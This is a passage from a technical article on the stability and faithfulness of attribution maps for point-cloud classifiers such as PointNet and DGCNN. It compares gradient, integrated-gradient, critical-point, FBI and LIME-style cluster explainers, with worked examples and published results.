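7. **Report faithfulness beside stability.** Yeh and colleagues observe that a map with the same scores for every input has perfect max-sensitivity, and a rule that always picks the six highest clusters in space would do nearly as well without consulting the network. A basic check is to remove random groups of clusters and correlate the sum of their scores with the resulting drop in the class score. When the scores are in the same units as the class score, the average squared gap between the two, which is a form of Yeh and colleagues' infidelity, is stricter. The check can change the verdict on an explainer: in the image tests of Kiourti and colleagues, SmoothGrad was the second most stable method and the least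 faithful.

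## Why gradient and critical-point maps change abruptly

Small noise can move a high attribution score from one point to another while the network's class score hardly changes, mainly because of max pooling. Each pooled feature takes its value from a single point, so that point gets all the credit for the feature even if another point's value is almost as high. When noise reverses their order, all the credit moves to the other point at once.

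### Gradients and critical points

S is the class score before the network converts it to a probability. In a plain gradient map, the score of point i is the length of ∂S/∂xᵢ, the vector of rates at which S changes with each of the point's three coordinates. A critical-point map gives 1 to every critical point and 0 to all the others.

Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks*, showed why both maps are so uneven. For a PointNet without the alignment steps, the chain rule gives

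∂S/∂xᵢ = Σₖ (∂S/∂gₖ) · (∂gₖ/∂xᵢ), where gₖ = max over j of hₖ(xⱼ)

Here gₖ is the k-th pooled feature and hₖ(xⱼ) is its value at point j. If point i supplies the maximum, the last factor is the slope of hₖ at xᵢ. Otherwise it is zero, because moving the point slightly does not change the maximum. A point that supplies no maximum has only zeros in its sum, so its gradient is exactly zero. At most F points supply the maxima of the F pooled features, so at least N − F of the N points get a score of zero.

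PointNet usually computes 1,024 features from 1,024 points, so the lower bound on the number of points with zero gradient is 0, which is uninformative. For a cloud of 4,096 points, the bound is 3,072. But many points have zero gradient even in the usual setting, because some points supply the maximum for several features. *Learning to Sample* (2018), which trains a network to pick useful subsets of a cloud, reports an average of 429 critical points per cloud for the basic PointNet on the ModelNet40 test set. The other 595 points, 58 percent of the cloud, have zero gradient. In the full PointNet, some of these points get a small gradient because they can still influence the alignment matrix.

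Many critical points contribute little to accuracy. *Learning to Sample* also ranks points by how many max-pooled features each one determines. The top 256 points alone gave an accuracy of 86.3 percent, against 87.3 percent for the whole cloud. The remaining 170 or so critical points therefore add about one percentage point, yet a critical-point map gives them the same score as the top 256. *Robustifying Point Cloud Networks by Refocusing* (Levi and Gilboa, 2023) uses the number of features a point determines as its score, which distinguishes among the critical points but still gives every other point a zero.

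Qi and colleagues proved that deleting non-critical points, or adding points whose features stay below the pooled maxima, does not change PointNet's output. They combine this with the continuity of the per-point feature function h to explain why the network withstands small shifts in the points. The argument does not extend to the critical-point map, because nearly the same pooled values can come from quite different points in two clouds.

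Levi and Gilboa's other result in the 2024 paper concerns the critical-point map's smoothness across the shape. Link each point to its nearest neighbours, and suppose that the links connect the whole cloud and that none is longer than h. (This h is a distance, not the per-point network.) Some points have the value 1 and others 0, so at least one link must join a 1 to a 0. A map with Lipschitz constant K changes by at most K times the distance between two points, which for this link means

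1 = |CP(i) − CP(j)| ≤ K · ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ ≤ K · h, and so K ≥ 1/h

If the longest link is 0.1, the constant is at least 10. Putting four times as many points on the same surface roughly halves the distances, which raises this lower bound to about 20. The critical-point map therefore gets less smooth as sampling gets denser. The proof doesn't depend on max pooling, only on the map having two values that both occur. For example, a map that always gave 1 to the airplane's tail and 0 to everything else would have the same lower bound, even though it would be perfectly stable under noise.

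### One feature and two points

Suppose one feature has the value 1.00 at point A, 0.98 at point B, and far lower values at all other points. If the feature rises by 2 per unit of distance at both A and B, jitter with sigma 0.01 shifts each of the two values independently, with standard deviation 0.02.

The lead of A over B is 0.02, and the noise in the difference has standard deviation 0.02·√2, or 0.028. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the probability that B overtakes A is

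Φ(−0.02 / 0.028) = Φ(−0.71) ≈ 0.24

In about 24 percent of draws, then, B supplies the maximum. The critical-point scores of A and B change from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the gradient credit for this feature moves in the same way. The classifier sees almost nothing of this. The average pooled value is

1.00 · 0.76 + 0.98 · 0.24 + 0.028 · 0.31 ≈ 1.004

where 0.31 is the height of the normal density at 0.71. The pooled value thus rises by about 0.004 on average. It varies from draw to draw by about 0.017, slightly less than the value at either point does.

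Less noise makes the jump rarer but not smaller. B overtakes A in 8 percent of draws when the noise in each value is 0.01, and in 0.2 percent when it is 0.005, but the whole score moves each time. Such rare jumps add little to the average change S_avg.

Gaps as small as 0.02 can arise in ordinary point clouds, such as 1,024 random points on a unit sphere with a feature equal to a point's height. Heights on a sphere are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so about five points lie within 0.01 of the highest one. At sigma 0.01, the original top point stays on top in only about 27 percent of draws, while the pooled value rises by about one percent. With 4,096 points, the 27 percent drops to 9 percent. Denser sampling therefore makes this feature's top point less stable under noise, which does not follow from the 1/h bound alone.

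On the sphere, the new winning point is nearly always close by, within a cap of radius 0.2 around the top. A measure that tolerates small shifts would ignore most of these changes. The shift can be much larger for a feature that responds equally to both wing tips of an airplane, because the credit can move across the whole object. Real maps also add up the credit from 1,024 features, and some of the swaps cancel out. Only a test on a trained network can show how often the total credit moves far.

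### Regions with a constant gradient

Max pooling is one of two sources of jumps in PointNet. The other is the ReLU, a unit that passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Both are made of straight pieces. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) concerns networks with both operations, and a maximum reduces to a ReLU through the identity

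max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + y

Without the alignment module, the remaining steps of a trained PointNet only multiply by fixed weights and add constants, so the class score S is piecewise linear. The space of possible clouds divides into regions. Within each region, S equals a constant plus a weighted sum of the coordinates, and the fixed weights in that sum are the gradient. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the same structure in an image network, where the gradient is constant on each region and undefined only on the boundaries.

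Noise does not change the gradient map if the input stays inside one linear region of the network. The estimate based on the matrix H of second derivatives works for smooth networks, but here it is zero and does not capture the changes, which all occur at region boundaries. At a boundary where the maximum switches to another point, that point gets the credit for the feature. At a ReLU boundary, a point can keep its features but have a different slope, so its score jumps while its place among the critical points stays the same.

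The network has a great many boundaries between regions. PointNet's per-point network has layers of 64, 64, 64, 128 and 1,024 units, which makes 1,344 units for each point and about 1.4 million for a cloud of 1,024 points. Most of these units feed only into values that pooling discards, so their switching does not affect the gradient. But jitter with sigma 0.01 moves the whole cloud by a length of 0.55 and is unlikely to stay inside one region. A test with a very small radius might stay inside one and show perfect stability, but that would be little evidence of stability at sigma 0.01.

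Because the alignment module multiplies the coordinates by a matrix that depends on them, the full PointNet is not linear within each region. Its gradient therefore changes gradually inside a region and still jumps at the boundaries.

### Integrated gradients

Plain gradients can also be zero for an input that determines the output, a weakness that led to a widely used alternative. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

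Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input x' that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from x' to x and averages the gradient on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + t(x − x'))/∂xᵢ dt

F is the output being explained, and i indexes the individual coordinates. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x'), a property called completeness. In the example above, with baseline 0, x gets a score of 1.

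Point clouds have no obvious counterpart to a black image. *InfoCons* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that PointNet classifies a cloud with every point at the origin, a seemingly natural choice, as a guitar with 99.2 percent certainty. With that cloud as the baseline, the scores for an airplane would explain the difference between the airplane and a shapeless "guitar".

The averaging removes the jumps only in some cases. If B has the larger value on the first part of the path and A on the last, noise shifts the crossing a little and the credit changes gradually. In the two-point example, the jump remains. With the two feature values as the inputs and (0, 0) as the baseline, A is larger along the whole straight line to (1.00, 0.98) and receives the full 1.00. After noise changes the values to 0.99 and 1.01, B is larger along the whole line and receives 1.01. When the two values are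 equal, the entire path lies on the boundary, where the gradient does not exist. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* uses the tie at (1, 1) to show that the method can then be undefined.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) shows more generally that integrated gradients may have no finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the input when a network uses ReLU or max functions. If the gradient itself has Lipschitz constant L, and the partial derivative for coordinate i is at most M in absolute value, then the score of coordinate i has a Lipschitz constant of at most M + L·|aᵢ − bᵢ|/2, where aᵢ and bᵢ are the ends of that coordinate's range. This bound covers smooth networks but not PointNet, which isn't smooth.

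An attribution method can split credit between inputs instead of giving it all to one. Sundararajan and colleagues compare their method, integrated gradients, with the Shapley–Shubik method from economics, which switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over all orders. For the minimum of two inputs at 1 and 3, integrated gradients credit only the smaller input, while Shapley–Shubik splits the credit equally. They consider the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective, but it matters a good deal for stability. For the maximum of 1.00 and 0.98, Shapley–Shubik gives A 0.51 and B 0.49. After the noise, the scores are 0.495 and 0.515, so they change by about as much as the feature values do.

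### Moving points toward the centre

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, wanted to score each point by how much deleting it worsens the prediction. Deletion is all or nothing, so it has no gradient. They replaced it with gradually moving the point toward the centre of the cloud, assuming that points at the centre carry little information about shape. To check this substitution, they deleted 100 of 1,024 points from one copy of each cloud and moved the same points to the centre in another. PointNet gave both copies the same class in more than 95 percent of pairs.

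The centre is the median of each coordinate, and rᵢ is the distance of point i from it. With L now standing for the classification loss, which is low when the true class gets a high probability, the score is

sᵢ = −rᵢ^(1+α) · ∂L/∂rᵢ

A positive score means moving the point inward would raise the loss. Zheng and colleagues set α to 1, so the rate is multiplied by the squared distance. A point at distance 1 gets four times the score of a point at distance 0.5 with the same rate.

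This map is still a gradient map, so it has the same jumps. In the basic PointNet, points that win no feature still score zero. When one point replaces another as the winner of a feature, the rate moves from the old winner to the new one. This jump is largest at the outer parts of the object because the score includes the squared distance. The loss also affects the scores. If only one other class is plausible, all the rates contain the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the true class. Noise that lowers p from 0.999 to 0.998 then doubles every score without changing the pattern, so the maps need rescaling before comparison.

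Zheng and colleagues tested the map by removing points rather than adding noise. They removed the 200 highest-scoring points from each ModelNet40 cloud, five at a time, and computed a new map after each step. PointNet's accuracy fell to 44.3 percent, compared with 58.1 percent for the best critical-point strategy and 87.7 percent for random removal. The new maps were needed because a point's importance depends on which other points remain. When Li and colleagues removed 500 points, DGCNN's accuracy was 89.87 percent with points chosen from a single map and 79.86 percent with points chosen from 20 successive maps. A single map of this kind is evidently a poor guide to what the network will rely on once the cloud has changed substantially.

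### How neighbour graphs add jumps

A small shift can have an abrupt effect at more places in DGCNN, which redraws the links between neighbouring points at each layer. *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) uses 20 links per point and four such layers. The features of a link depend on the point's position and the offset to the neighbour, and the network keeps only the largest value of each feature over the 20 links. PointNet is the special case in which each point's only neighbour is itself.

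The neighbour that attains each local maximum can change, just as the point that attains the maximum over the cloud can. Changes in the list of neighbours cause more serious jumps. When the 20th and 21st nearest neighbours change places, they are equally far from the point but usually in different directions, so the link features can change abruptly. The class score itself can therefore jump in DGCNN, whereas in PointNet it is continuous and only its gradient jumps.

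The first layer's neighbour lists change even under mild noise. On a sphere with 1,024 random points, a point's 20 nearest neighbours extend to a distance of about 0.28. At that distance, the typical gap between one neighbour and the next is 0.007, while jitter with sigma 0.01 changes the distance between two points by about 0.014. By this estimate, each point exchanges 0.8 of its 20 neighbours on average, or roughly 800 of the 20,480 links. Many exchanges have little effect because a neighbour on the edge of the list determines only some of the features. Later layers search for neighbours among features that have already changed, so differences can build up.

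Redrawing the graph raises accuracy on clean ModelNet40 clouds only from 92.2 to 92.9 percent, so someone who wants stable maps might give it up. This would not fully solve the problem, because even a graph drawn once from jittered coordinates differs from the clean cloud's graph. A tester could measure how much of the change in a map comes from the graph by making the noisy copies use the clean cloud's links.

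DGCNN's use of neighbours also spreads credit across more points. A point that the final max pooling doesn't select can still affect a neighbour that is selected. The usual DGCNN also combines the final maximum with an average or sum, to which every point contributes. Consistent with this, Levi and Gilboa found low gradients in the less distinctive parts of an airplane, such as the base of a wing, where PointNet's gradients were zero.

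### Scores from before the pooling step

Levi and Gilboa's own explainer avoids the competition between points by reading the features before max pooling. Feature Based Interpretability, or FBI, adds up the absolute values of all the features of a point:

FBI(i) = Σₖ |hₖ(xᵢ)|

FBI needs no gradient and has no settings to choose. A close runner-up scores nearly as high as the winner, so FBI measures what a point could contribute rather than what it contributes in this sample. The table shows the explainers' results for the two-point example when noise changes the values from 1.00 and 0.98 to 0.99 and 1.01. The gradient here is the rate at which the pooled value changes with each point's feature value.

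| Explainer | Scores of A and B before noise | Scores of A and B after noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Critical points | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 and 0 | 0 and 1.01 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.495 and 0.515 |
| FBI | 1.00 and 0.98 | 0.99 and 1.01 |

FBI's scores barely change, but their order still reverses, and with one feature it does so in the same 24 percent of draws. FBI would therefore appear far more stable than the gradient if measured by the distance between maps, but only equally stable if measured by a Jaccard index for the single highest point.

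To test faithfulness, Levi and Gilboa removed 10 to 90 percent of the points, highest scores first, and measured the area under the accuracy curve over all 2,468 test clouds of ModelNet40. A lower area means that the explainer's high scores went to points that were necessary for accurate classification. They tested PointNet and DGCNN, as well as RPC, which combines the most robust parts of other networks, and GDANet, which processes contours and flat areas separately.

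| Explainer | PointNet | DGCNN | RPC | GDANet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 68.65 | 55.60 | 66.12 | 59.43 |
| Critical points | 64.08 | 51.66 | 61.93 | 57.85 |
| Gradients | 61.95 | 50.64 | 59.71 | 54.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 59.51 | 41.38 | 56.63 | 48.65 |
| LIME, better of two settings | 50.68 | 34.80 | 47.22 | 43.52 |
| FBI | 39.20 | 41.05 | 43.57 | 40.00 |

FBI came first on three of the four networks. On DGCNN, the surrogate explainer LIME did clearly better than FBI, at 34.80 against 41.05, and integrated gradients almost matched FBI. LIME took about 50 seconds per cloud in this setting, and FBI took a few thousandths of a millisecond. Li and colleagues also found LIME strongest on DGCNN, where removing the 500 highest-scoring points left accuracy at 45.22 percent with their version of LIME and 75.08 percent with a close predecessor of FBI.

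The test suits FBI because FBI ranks both A and B near the top in the two-point example. Removing A alone lowers the pooled value only from 1.00 to 0.98, because B takes over, and the value falls substantially only when both are removed. A gradient map gives B a score of zero. Levi and Gilboa point out that once the critical points are gone, the order of the remaining points is arbitrary. In PointNet, this happens after about 42 percent of the cloud has been removed. The gradient may still correctly describe what the network used in the intact cloud. Li and colleagues add that accuracy can also fall because the remaining points no longer resemble anything in the training data.

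A more basic objection to maps made from pooled or unpooled features is that they ignore the classifier. FBI gives the same map for every class, and a feature with large values counts in full even if the classifier gives it no weight. It is doubtful that such a map explains a prediction at all.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Point Clouds using Gradient-based Visualisations* (Tayyub, Sarmad and Schönborn) computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the features before pooling, averages it over all points to get one weight per feature, and scores each point by the weighted sum of its features. In PointNet, the average is the same whichever point holds a feature's maximum, so the map does not jump when a different point takes over the maximum. ReLUs in the classifier still cause jumps. Further steps drop the lowest-scoring points and recompute the map, and noise could change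 which points are dropped.

Tayyub and colleagues' removal test measured areas on a scale from 0 to 1, where a lower area is better if the highest-scoring points are removed first. In that order, the new method reached 0.53 on PointNet, compared with 0.89 for the map of Zheng and colleagues and 0.90 for plain gradients. Gradients had an area of 0.91 when the lowest-scoring points were removed first, so reversing the gradient ranking made little difference. The new method's advantage was smaller on DGCNN, at 0.82 against 0.93 for both older maps.

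### Smoothness across a shape and stability under noise

Levi and Gilboa show that FBI maps look smooth, whereas gradient and critical-point maps have scattered spots. They also write that an importance measure should not react to small sampling changes. Smoothness describes how scores vary between neighbouring points in one cloud, while stability under noise describes how the same point's score changes between two versions of the cloud. A map that fades evenly from nose to tail is smooth, but it would still be very unstable if a little jitter reversed it. Levi and Gilboa did not test FBI with jitter. Their tests with rotated clouds and with stray points produced large changes in the scores, but those are different kinds of input change.

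For a PointNet without alignment, the smoothness of an FBI map is connected to its stability under noise. A point's FBI score depends only on its own position, so noise added to other points cannot affect it. The same function of position determines how scores differ between neighbouring points and how one point's score changes when it moves. If that function changes slowly in every direction, the map is both smooth and stable.

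Comparing neighbouring points on a surface shows only how the function changes along that surface. Jitter also moves points off the surface, where the function may be much steeper, and the map of a clean cloud does not show this steepness. In the full PointNet, the alignment matrix makes each point's score depend on the other points as well. The neighbour lists in DGCNN have the same effect, and even FBI can change abruptly there.

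## Explanations built from groups of points

A gradient map changes abruptly when noise shifts the attribution for a feature from one point to its neighbour. Surrogate explainers for point clouds avoid this when both points are in the same cluster, because they give each cluster a single score. They typically use between 20 and 128 clusters. However, they add two sources of variation: how the cloud is divided into clusters and which clusters are removed from each altered copy.

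### LIME for point clouds

Most of these explainers derive from LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Surrogate Model-Based Explainability Methods for Point Cloud NNs*, adapted it from images to point clouds. Their version has five steps:

1. Farthest point sampling picks C points spread over the object as starting centres.
2. The k-means algorithm assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. This gives C clusters.
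3. The explainer draws P random removal patterns. Each pattern keeps or removes every cluster independently, usually with equal probability.
4. The network processes the P reduced clouds, and the explainer records the score of the class that the network predicted for the full cloud.
5. A weighted linear fit relates these scores to the presence or absence of each cluster.

The fit chooses the coefficients β that minimise

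Σᵢ πᵢ (fᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ)²

where fᵢ is the network's output for pattern i, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if the pattern keeps cluster j and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient βⱼ is the score of cluster j in the explanation map. The weight πᵢ favours patterns that keep most of the cloud. It equals exp(−d²/2w²), where w is a kernel width of 0.25 and d is the cosine distance between the pattern and a list of ones. For a pattern that keeps m of C clusters, d is 1 − √(m/C). With 32 clusters, the weight is 0.87 if 24 remain and 0.50 if 16 remain.

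Image versions of LIME paint over the removed regions. Tan and Kotthaus delete the points instead, which works because max pooling accepts any number of points. Setting the coordinates to zero or to an average would leave overlapping points that the network might respond to.

They tested the maps on 1,000 ModelNet40 clouds with PointNet. They removed the points with the most positive scores and, separately, those with the most negative scores, then checked whether the two removals moved the class score in opposite directions. When they removed 15 percent of the points, LIME scored 0.62 on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher is better. Integrated gradients scored 0.48 and plain gradients −0.57. This is evidence of faithfulness, but it does not show whether the explanations are stable.

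LIME is also less sensitive than a gradient to which of two close competitors has the larger feature value. In the two-point example, with feature values of 1.00 at A and 0.98 at B, suppose the points lie in different clusters and the feature drops to 0 when both are missing. Removing A lowers the feature by 0.02 if B is present and by 1.00 if B is absent. Random patterns include both cases equally often, so A's coefficient is the average, 0.51, and B's is 0.49. These coefficients equal the Shapley–Shubik scores, so noise that reverses the order of A and B changes them only slightly.

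### Other ways to weight the patterns

Cosine distance depends only on how many clusters are missing. A cloud without a wing tip gets the same weight as one without a patch of fuselage. SMILE, the method of Ahmadi and colleagues, replaces cosine distance with a statistical distance between the coordinates of the full and the reduced cloud. For each axis, let F₁(x) and F₂(x) be the shares of points in the two clouds whose coordinate is at most x. The Wasserstein version computes

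WD = ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| dx

adds up the results for the three axes, and converts the total to a weight with a kernel like LIME's. Two other versions use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the two curves, and the Anderson–Darling distance, which emphasises their tails.

Changing the distance measure made little difference on the one airplane Ahmadi and colleagues used to compare settings. LIME and SMILE highlighted the same clusters on the tail and wings. With 32 clusters, the linear fit's R², the share of the variation in the outputs it accounts for, was 0.529 for LIME and 0.536 to 0.539 for the three versions of SMILE.

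Ahmadi and colleagues prefer the Anderson–Darling version because its average loss was close to zero and its fit hardly depended on the kernel width. Their figures suggest that both results arose because every pattern had the same tiny weight. At 64 and 128 clusters, the version's weighted squared error is almost exactly one hundred-millionth of the unweighted error, which is what equal weights of that size would produce. The fit would then be an ordinary unweighted one, which has zero average loss by construction and does not depend on the kernel width. Such a fit also has an advantage in R², because their formula for R² uses unweighted errors.

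Kernel SHAP uses the same kind of linear fit but chooses the weights so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. A pattern that keeps m of C clusters gets the weight

(C − 1) / ( binom(C, m) · m · (C − m) )

where binom(C, m) is the number of ways to choose m clusters from C. The heaviest patterns keep almost nothing or almost everything. With 32 clusters, the 64 patterns that keep exactly one cluster or remove exactly one hold about a quarter of the total weight, out of more than four billion possible patterns. LIME's coin flips nearly always keep about half the clusters. As Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, point out, those are the patterns with the least individual importance in Shapley's formula.

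Tan and Kotthaus consider Kernel SHAP's weights poorly suited to point clouds. When a cloud is split into 32 clusters, a single cluster has about 32 points, too few to preserve the overall shape of an airplane, yet Kernel SHAP's fit depends heavily on how the network responds to such fragments. In their removal test, Kernel SHAP scored −0.21, compared with 0.62 for LIME. Ahmadi and colleagues found that Kernel SHAP's maps became inconsistent as the number of clusters grew, though they suspect that the method needed more patterns.

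### Object parts in place of clusters

A k-means cluster may contain half a wing and a piece of fuselage, and its borders depend on how many clusters the user chooses. Mulawade, Garth and Wiebel (2025), in *XAI for Point Cloud Data Using Perturbations Based on Meaningful Segmentation*, show that this number can change which parts of a chair appear important. With 3 clusters, the most important part was the top of the chair. As they raised the number to 12, importance moved to the front left corner of the seat and the bottom of the right leg. They saw similar behaviour with two other clustering algorithms.

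Some change is expected, because removing a third of a chair is a different test from removing a twelfth of it. Both maps may correctly show what happens when their own clusters are removed. But readers who saw only one map would name a different part as the reason for the prediction than readers who saw only the other.

Mulawade and colleagues replace the clusters with object parts, using a segmentation network that labels every point with a part such as "wing", "engine" or "leg". They trained one network for each of 16 object categories, and the explainer uses the one for the category the classifier predicts. A part can consist of separate pieces, such as the two wheels of a motorbike, so an optional step splits them with clustering algorithms. Splitting the wheels of one motorbike showed that the front wheel had more influence than the rear.

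The explainer computes two scores for each part. The absence score is the size of the change in the class score when the part disappears:

S(part) = |P(a) − P(a')|

where a is the full cloud, a' is the cloud without the part, and P is the class score. The presence score comes from the opposite test, which keeps one part and removes all the others. Because of the absolute value, the absence score doesn't distinguish a part that supports the prediction from one that counts against it.

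To remove a part, the method moves all the part's points onto one randomly chosen point of the remaining object. On an airplane, the choice of that point had no effect on any of the classifier's outputs. For PointNet, this follows from max pooling, since extra copies of a point already present can't raise any maximum, so the result is the same as deleting the part. A network that also averages over points would not have this property.

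Because the method tests each part once, its maps vary very little between reruns, but it can miss parts that substitute for each other. In the two-point example, A would score only 0.02 and B zero, and noise can reverse the two scores. Scores also depended on the remaining parts in Mulawade and colleagues' airplanes. The wings scored highest on four airplanes with two engines and the fuselage on four with four engines, probably because the extra engines stayed behind when the wings moved and still marked where the wings had been.

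The segmentation networks are only 65 to 80 percent accurate, and a wrong prediction by the classifier selects the wrong segmentation network. The parts are easier to understand than k-means clusters, but identifying them requires a second network, and noise can cause errors in that network too.

### Noise in the network's outputs

Jitter can change a cluster map by changing the network's outputs on the reduced clouds, the borders of the clusters, or both. A rerun also draws new removal patterns, which can change the map even without jitter. These causes need different remedies, so it makes sense to examine them separately.

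Suppose first that the clusters and the removal patterns stay fixed. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, worked out what LIME's coefficients approach as the number of patterns grows. If the kernel is wide enough to give all patterns about the same weight, the limit is

βⱼ = (average output with cluster j present) − (average output with cluster j absent)

Each coefficient is thus a weighted sum of network outputs. If jitter changes every output by at most 0.01, each of the two averages changes by at most 0.01, and the coefficient by at most 0.02. The actual change is usually smaller, and an equal shift in all the outputs cancels out.

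If the clusters and perturbation patterns are fixed, moving the points slightly can change LIME's coefficients for PointNet only slightly, because PointNet's class score is continuous in the coordinates. Gradients have no such guarantee, and neither do LIME's coefficients for DGCNN, whose outputs can jump when neighbour lists change.

The explanation depends on the network's outputs for clouds with about half the clusters missing. A network that confidently classifies the full airplane before and after the noise is added may be near a decision boundary for half an airplane, where its outputs can change much more. Checking that the prediction for the full cloud is unchanged does not rule this out. SMILE has another, probably minor, source of change because its pattern weights depend on the coordinates, while LIME's depend only on the patterns.

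### Redrawn clusters

If the explainer forms new clusters from the jittered cloud, points near a border can switch clusters. By a rough calculation, the borders on a unit sphere with 1,024 points and 32 clusters of similar size have a total length of about 37, and jitter with sigma 0.01 moves about 24 points across them even if the centres stay in place. With 128 clusters, the borders are twice as long and about 49 points cross. Shifts in the centres cause more points to switch, particularly if farthest point sampling starts from different points.

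Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a simple detector that outputs 1 if an entire shape is present and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one region, that region gets a coefficient of 1. If the shape spans p regions, each gets about 1/2^(p−1), so the coefficient halves when even a tiny piece of the shape falls into a second region. For a network that needs a complete tail fin to recognise an airplane, a few points crossing a cluster border could therefore cut the fin's score from 1 to 0.5.

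Cluster borders can thus bring back the kind of jump that grouping removes, and more elaborate clustering may not prevent it. *MiSS* (Xing and Lagniez, 2026) adds an estimate of local curvature to the coordinates before running k-means. The resulting clusters should follow the object's shape better, but noise also roughens the small neighbourhoods used to estimate curvature.

The choice of regions also determines what a map can show. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) applied LIME to a classifier of scanned documents that often relied on printed identification codes. When each block of text was its own region, the code ranked first in 15 of 60 documents. With a standard image segmentation, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, because the regions mixed it with its surroundings. In a point cloud, a large cluster could hide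 a small part that decides the classification in the same way.

### Random removals

The random removal patterns alone can change how the clusters rank. PointNet always gives the same output for the same reduced cloud, so the variation comes from the linear fit. A weighted sum of clusters can't reproduce the network's outputs exactly, and each set of patterns leads to different errors, which raise or lower the coefficients.

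Let s be the standard deviation of the errors. The standard error of a regression coefficient is roughly s divided by the square root of P and by the standard deviation of the input variable. That standard deviation is 0.5 for a cluster that is present half the time, which gives

SE(βⱼ) ≈ s / (0.5 · √P) = 2s / √P

Ahmadi and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.023 for 32 clusters and 1,000 patterns. Its square root, s, is about 0.15, which gives each coefficient a standard error of about 0.010. The standard error of the difference between two coefficients is √2 times as large, or about 0.014. Clusters whose scores differ by less than this can therefore easily swap ranks on a rerun, even with no noise in the input.

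This is an estimate from the reported error, not a measurement, and it ignores the kernel weights. With cosine distance and a kernel width of 0.25, the weights would raise the estimate by only a few percent. Another table in the same paper gives an error of 0.030 for a nearly identical setting, which would make the standard error 0.011.

*S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) uses similar reasoning to decide how many patterns an explanation needs. Its fitting method adds one feature at a time, but its formula for comparing two scores also applies here. If one run shows a gap of 0.014 between two clusters' scores, the gap in a second run varies around this value with a standard deviation of about 0.019, because both runs contain sampling error. The second run therefore has about a 24 percent chance of reversing the clusters' order. Lowering this chance to 5 percent takes about 5,400 patterns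 instead of 1,000, or roughly half a minute per cloud instead of 5.6 seconds at the speed Tan and Kotthaus report.

### How many clusters the patterns can support

A standard error of 0.010 is harmless if the scores are around 0.5 and serious if they are around 0.02. The reported R² values make it possible to compare the two. When patterns are coin flips, the typical coefficient (the root mean square over all clusters) is about

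√( (P / C) · R² / (1 − R²) )

times its standard error. Adjusted R² is the right version to use here, since it corrects for the ability of a fit with many coefficients to match random errors. If q is the resulting ratio, the correlation between the maps of two runs can be at most about q²/(1 + q²). The table applies these formulas to LIME with 1,000 patterns. Its last two columns are derived estimates that again ignore the kernel weights.

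| Test | Clusters | R² | Adjusted R² | Typical coefficient ÷ standard error | Highest expected correlation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadi and colleagues, one airplane | 32 | 0.529 | 0.513 | 5.7 | 0.97 |
| | 64 | 0.300 | 0.252 | 2.3 | 0.84 |
| | 128 | 0.285 | 0.180 | 1.3 | 0.63 |
| Tan and Kotthaus, ModelNet40 test clouds | 20 | 0.239 | 0.223 | 3.8 | 0.93 |
| | 64 | 0.249 | 0.198 | 2.0 | 0.79 |
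| | 128 | 0.345 | 0.249 | 1.6 | 0.72 |

The two papers disagree about how fidelity changes with the number of clusters. Between the smallest and largest number, R² falls from 0.53 to 0.29 in one paper and rises from 0.24 to 0.35 in the other. They fitted different outputs (class probabilities in the first, scores before conversion to probabilities in the second), and Ahmadi and colleagues used a single airplane. Both sets of figures indicate that, across reruns, the highest-scoring clusters may still stand out clearly but the order of the rest is largely a matter of chance. With the 128 clusters and 1,000 patterns that Tan and Kotthaus recommend, a typical coefficient is less than twice its standard error.

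One reason for the decline is that the outputs vary less. Rashid and colleagues showed this for a photograph of a hyena. As they raised the number of regions from 50 to 200, removing a random half of them gave nearly the same output each time, which left little variation for the linear fit to explain. The airplane follows the same pattern, since its squared error and R² imply that the standard deviation of the outputs fell from about 0.22 with 32 clusters to 0.03 with 128. The photograph's outputs settled near zero, whereas the airplane's probably stayed high. With 128 clusters, each has only about 8 points, so removing half the clusters at random resembles thinning the whole cloud, which PointNet tolerates well.

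Rashid and colleagues address the problem by varying the share of regions each pattern keeps, from almost none to almost all, and correcting the weights accordingly. On 150 photographs, their method produced a wider range of outputs and clearer contrasts between regions. They did not measure whether reruns agreed more closely.

When Ahmadi and colleagues made every point its own cluster, giving 1,024 clusters for 1,000 patterns, neither LIME nor SMILE found the important parts of the airplane. A linear fit then has more coefficients than outputs, so many sets of coefficients match the data equally well. Tan and Kotthaus report an R² of 0.883 in the same setting, but a fit with so many coefficients would score high for almost any network.

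With 32 clusters, the airplane's map varied below 750 patterns and stayed the same above that number. This threshold probably depends on the gap between the scores of the sixth and seventh clusters, because the maps highlighted only the top six. An airplane with a smaller gap would need more patterns. The formula for the standard error doesn't explain the threshold by itself, since the error falls by only 13 percent between 750 and 1,000 patterns.

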